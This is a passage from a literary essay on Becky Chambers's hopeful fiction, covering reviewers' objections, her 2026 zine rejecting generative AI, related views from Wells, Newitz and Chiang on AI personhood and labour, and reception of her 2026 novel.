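David, an activist, writes in his review that he had left public schoolteaching and union organising because the pandemic had exhausted him. He was taking a break of his own when he read the dedication. Mosscap's assurance that it is enough to exist and marvel at the world relieved him at first, but he came to distrust it and to worry that solarpunk was his "guiltiest pleasure", an escape from injustices he benefits from. He concluded that Mosscap's advice may suit Panga but is not enough in the present, when people still have to fight.

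David kept volunteering with Sunrise, a youth climate movement, and campaigning for free buses. He ends by defending the novellas. He argues that people fighting for a better world need some sense of how it would feel to live there, and that art keeps them disciplined enough to hope and to fight. His case is only limited evidence against Harris's warning, because he was an organiser long before he read the book.

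On Strange Horizons' *Critical Friends Episode 17 on Imagining Hopefully*, the reviewer Jacqueline Nyathi said that hopeful science fiction in general tends to go "a little too hopeful". Nyathi, who has lived through dystopia, prefers stories that begin with everything falling apart and explore what people will do about it. Chambers limits the frightening moments in her books because she thinks they are infrequent in life, but they are more common in some people's lives than in others'.

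Harris argues that any society capable of lasting would have countless conflicts and stresses. Chambers seems to accept this in her remarks at McGill, but her novellas show little of that strain. The Adventure Journal reviewer sees a society still experimenting with ways to live and coping with its past. David describes one where everybody has dignity and wants for nothing, and where the villages always give Dex and Mosscap a dazzling welcome. Even in the settlement that rejects automation for fear of sliding back into the Factory Age, they find only another person to talk to. The Pangans do disagree, but hardly anyone suffers for it, and the people their society has failed are hard to find.

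Chambers also leaves out how the Pangans got there. David contrasts this with Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novels and with *Everything for Everyone*, an imagined oral history of a New York commune after a revolution, both of which describe the way to a new society. A reviewer for Strange Horizons noticed the same gap in *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* but excused it as outside the story's scope. Chambers says the aftermath is what interests her, which is a good reason for a novelist to skip the struggle. But she also wants to show that the struggle was worth it, and readers can't judge that without seeing what people went through.

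David's most pointed objection is that Chambers says even less about how the Pangans ended oppression based on identity than about how they gave up fossil fuels. He shares the scholar Rhys Williams's worry that solarpunk has an "underlying whiteness" and tends to blur racial inequality instead of showing people overcome it. Chambers comes closest to an answer when she talks about queer characters. Nobody in her books has to come out, and she asked on Spirits what the point would be of a queer person writing a universe where queer people weren't "effortlessly accepted".

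This is a convincing reason to leave homophobia out, since readers who live with prejudice get somewhere to rest from it. But it does not explain how a society frees itself from racism, which is the history David is asking for. The Wayfarers novels give more of that kind of history, at least about class. As Chambers explained on Spirits, the wealthy left the ruined Earth first and settled on Mars, while everybody else had to strip the cities for material to build the Exodus Fleet. By the time of the novels, the two groups have come together on many things, but a wide gulf remains between them.

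## Her rejection of generative AI and her new novel, 2026

After two series full of likeable robots, readers wanted to know what Chambers thought of the products now sold as AI. By October 2026, she had answered them in *I Do Not Like These Robots*, a zine (a small self-published magazine) on her website. It is about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other media after training on large amounts of human work. The French journalist Michaël Szadkowski described the zine in a short post of 27 October, also titled *I Do Not Like These Robots* (2026). He reports that she dislikes generative AI, refuses to use it, and keeps the zine in her pocket for conversations on the subject. He does not give her reasons. The word "these" in the title is at least compatible with the "lifelong love of robots" she had mentioned to Maxwell.

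Szadkowski mentions no views on AI risk, safety or regulation either, and Chambers didn't raise these topics in her March newsletter or in her May 2026 conversation with The Planetary Society. Her closest remark was about who should explore space, not about chatbots. She contrasted astronauts with machines that respond to every situation in the same way, and said astronauts are "deeply emotive social animals", which she called a strength that can also be a weakness.

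### Whether the refusal contradicts her fiction

Chambers's refusal to use generative AI is consistent with her fiction. Her books ask readers to respect beings with feelings and wishes of their own, like Sidra and Mosscap, and respecting a being doesn't require anyone to use it. If today's systems feel nothing, her refusal wrongs nobody. If they do feel something, she is following the Pangans, who stopped their factories as soon as the robots became conscious. She would contradict her fiction only by arguing that no machine could ever be a person, and Szadkowski doesn't report her saying that.

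The novels are less helpful for working out whether a real system feels anything. Readers can see into Sidra's mind, and the Pangans never have to wonder whether their robots are conscious. But a chatbot's user sees only its words, and a chatbot can describe loneliness movingly whether or not it is lonely.

### How Wells, Newitz and Chiang answer

Martha Wells addressed the same puzzle in Scientific American's *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*. The main character of her Murderbot Diaries is a part-human, part-machine security guard that hacks the device its owners use to control it. When the interviewer asked whether ChatGPT should count as a person, Wells replied that ChatGPT, unlike Murderbot, is not a machine intelligence. She called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term for software that matches patterns in words, and thought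 the real thing was many years away.

Wells made claims about both intelligence and sentience, the capacity to feel, without separating them. Language models have become far more capable since she spoke, and it is now hard to argue that they aren't intelligent in any sense. But a very capable system might still feel nothing, which would be enough to justify treating ChatGPT differently from Murderbot.

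Wells also suspects that fiction helped sell these products. Her interviewer admitted resenting them but loving fictional AIs. Wells wondered whether such affection had given "the whole scam of AI" its foothold, because years of stories had convinced people that thinking machines were possible and had now arrived. McWilliams's interviews with readers of *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* lend this a little support. But being willing to engage with the subject of AI is very different from trusting a product, and Chambers had published both series before chatbots reached a mass audience.

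Newitz, who had discussed imaginary societies with Chambers in 2023, criticises AI developers by taking them at their word. In *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* (2025), an issue of their newsletter The Hypothesis, Newitz lists the usual questions about robots, such as whether they will take our jobs, rise up and destroy us, or obey us. Newitz argues that white people asked much the same about Black Americans under segregation, and that these are the worst questions to begin with if developers really are about to create a new kind of person. Newitz would rather ask where robots will want to live and how they will cope with traumatic memories.

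Newitz's novella *Automatic Noodle* follows four robots who try to run a noodle restaurant in 2060s San Francisco. They have won the right to move and work freely, but they can't vote, open a bank account or legally own a business. Newitz expects that AI people would be oppressed if they emerged today, because companies already think of them as a source of money.

The Pangans asked their robots what they wanted, as Newitz recommends. But Newitz's comparison with segregation works only for machines that are persons and mean no harm. Asking how to control a system that isn't a person oppresses nobody, and if a machine were a person who wanted to hurt others, people would still have good reason to ask how to control it.

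The question about jobs is also hard to dismiss. The reviewer of Newitz's *Automatic Noodle* in *SFRA Review* (2026) thinks it is bold and probably unfortunate to advocate AI rights while companies are replacing artists, writers and translators with generative AI. The reviewer blames employers, who profit from software that never demands fair pay. Newitz could accept that, having traced the usual questions about robots to an "ownership class" that wants to control its workers and enjoy their endless care.

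Ted Chiang, whose novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about artificial sentience, is also concerned with owners. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), published three days after Szadkowski's post, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders asked him how to write about thinking machines without feeding the belief that Silicon Valley is about to build one. Chiang said it was very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour, and very hard to see the reverse. He also objected that AI's promoters call it just a tool, like a hammer, while promising that it will transform the world as no hammer could. Chambers's remark to Wendell about tools concerned technology in general, so it doesn't show what she thinks of generative AI.

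Chiang told Anders that no writer can guarantee that readers will understand a story. He suggested setting it in the distant future or an invented world, or explaining the science so carefully that nobody could mistake the machine for a language model. Both of Chambers's series already had such settings, but readers still asked her about generative AI. Anders has the same problem with readers who ask how her fictional AIs are meant as commentary on ChatGPT.

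A zine lets Chambers reply without changing a story to make the point. She prefers to leave such questions open in her fiction. When her host at The Planetary Society complained about the astronauts' decision at the end of *To Be Taught, if Fortunate*, she said she had meant to provoke him and that readers had to work out their own answer.

Chiang has also warned about products that seem like people. In 2023, GeekWire quoted him as saying that any corporation will try to make customers think "a product is a person", because it benefits from how people behave towards a person. A company that sells conversation, for example, wants customers to keep talking. The manufacturers who removed the AIs' faces in the Wayfarers galaxy had the opposite incentive, because they wanted customers to feel little for the old model and buy a replacement. A product's friendly or blank face is therefore poor evidence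 of whether it has a mind.

### Fortune and Colibri

Chambers's new novel, *As You Wake, Break the Shell*, came out in the same month as Szadkowski's post. It is the first of two books in a new setting, and its most interesting case of personhood is an animal. In her newsletter, *At long last, a new book* (2026), she called it "maybe the most personal thing I've written yet". She told The Bookseller that she is an incurable romantic, but had been nervous about centring a book on a love story for the first time.

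The lovers are Cora, a pilot who fetches water for the colony planet Fortune, and Signy, a botanist. Fortune's air is poisonous, so people wear spacesuits outside. Lydia Harris explains why the planet is so isolated in *As You Wake, Break the Shell, by Becky Chambers* (2026), a review that Mark Yon posted on SFFWorld. Anyone could start a colony and receive starting resources, but the colonists then had to fend for themselves. They can rejoin the wider network only by working out space travel on their own.

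The Necromancy Never Pays blog post *As You Wake, Break the Shell* (2026) says the colony values people by how much they can work and often leaves the old and the sick behind. Signy illegally grows plants to make medicine for them because she thinks it cruel to ask people to pay for their lives. Cora needs her help too. Hachette UK's blurb, *As You Wake, Break the Shell* (2026), explains that Cora's bond with Colibri, the creature she pilots, has given her a dangerous condition, and that she could lose her licence if she seeks treatment.

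Signy's patients on Fortune are people whom society has failed, who are hard to find on Panga. The Fortune colony is close to a dystopia. Wells told Scientific American that she distrusts that word because people who use it feel excused from fixing anything. Signy does try to fix something, though she can only do it in secret.

Colibri is a rorqual, one of the giant spacefaring animals that Chambers calls "space whales". The publisher describes Colibri as an "alien animal", but the blogger at Necromancy Never Pays sees an intelligent creature whom people treat as an animal. The blogger also describes rorquals as engineered for human use. Cora doesn't think Colibri exists to serve her, and readers learn through her that rorquals have untapped abilities. Chambers leaves the details for the sequel, *As You Grow, Seek the Light*.

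Colibri's position is much like Sidra's, since both belong to a kind of being designed for work and both have a friend who sees more in them than that. Readers will find Colibri easier to accept because many people doubt that software can feel anything, but few doubt that a whale can. They can therefore start by considering what they owe Colibri.

Chambers thinks people can take a creature's interests seriously without always putting them first. She told The Planetary Society that she is in "constant ethical crisis" over her effect on the living world. Earlier in 2026, she unpacked her snow boots in Iceland and found a spider that had travelled with her. She hated killing it, but did so because she didn't want to introduce a new species. An astronaut in *To Be Taught, if Fortunate* faces a similar choice over an animal that has got aboard the ship, a scene Chambers called her "personal nightmare".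 She thinks ending a life can be compassionate, but should never be taken lightly.

### A gentle book about a hard place

Reviewers found the story much gentler than its setting. Lydia Harris calls it primarily a cosy romance, in which the lovers communicate perfectly and easily resolve any difficulty. Half of the story takes place years later, when they are happily married, so readers know from the start that all will be well. Harris felt that this removed the suspense, and she found the couple too perfect to believe in. She warns that she doesn't much enjoy romance, and expects the book to divide Chambers's fans.

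Others liked it more. The Realms of My Mind reviewer gives the novel four stars out of five in *As You Wake, Break the Shell by Becky Chambers* (2026) and finds tension in it despite the guaranteed happy ending. In *As You Wake, Break the Shell* (2026), on the blog Random Alex, a reviewer for Locus calls it "brilliant" and admires the way it jumps from Chapter 1 to Chapter 764. The blogger at Necromancy Never Pays finds the jumps needlessly confusing and the cliffhanger ending unsatisfying, but praises the characters. The blogger also mentions recipes, including one for dumpling soup, and an old man and a young girl who win the reader's affection and are gone before the end.

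Chambers had expected some of this. She told The Planetary Society that the book had a "really funky format" and places she fully expected people to love and loathe. According to Lydia Harris, Chambers writes in her author's note that her brother died and that she struggled to write at all. Harris suspects that grief made the book cosier. This is a reviewer's guess, but it fits what Chambers said at McGill about writing more gently when she is scared and angry.

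### Her latest words on hope

Two Salt Lake City booksellers advertised the book as "a queer, hopepunk novel" in a listing for an event on Chambers's autumn tour, SLUG Magazine's *Thrive in Daunting Times Through Hopepunk Futures with Becky Chambers* (2026). The description is theirs, but Chambers had moved closer to Rowland's idea of hopepunk in May, when she told The Planetary Society that she writes hopeful futures as a way of "resisting the fear" and of defying the idea that such futures may never come. She added that people also have to do the work and not give up.

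She also said that when she wrote *To Be Taught, if Fortunate*, she despaired of official support for space science but took hope from seeing members of the public pay for projects such as LightSail, The Planetary Society's spacecraft. She imagined this on a larger scale and gave her astronauts a citizen-funded space programme. Such a programme may never exist, but she had a real example to build on, and she did not claim to have one for Panga.

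The same novella contains one of her harshest tests of kindness. The crew grieve over the one animal they had to kill, then spend months trapped on a planet where creatures clinging to the ship keep them from sleeping. By the time they escape, the narrator is glad to see the creatures die, and she almost lets herself out of the airlock. Chambers told The Planetary Society that people with the best intentions will lash out and make mistakes if their "animal needs" go unmet. This is a stronger argument for comfort than the one in her 2017 essay, because it means rest also protects the people and animals around an exhausted person.
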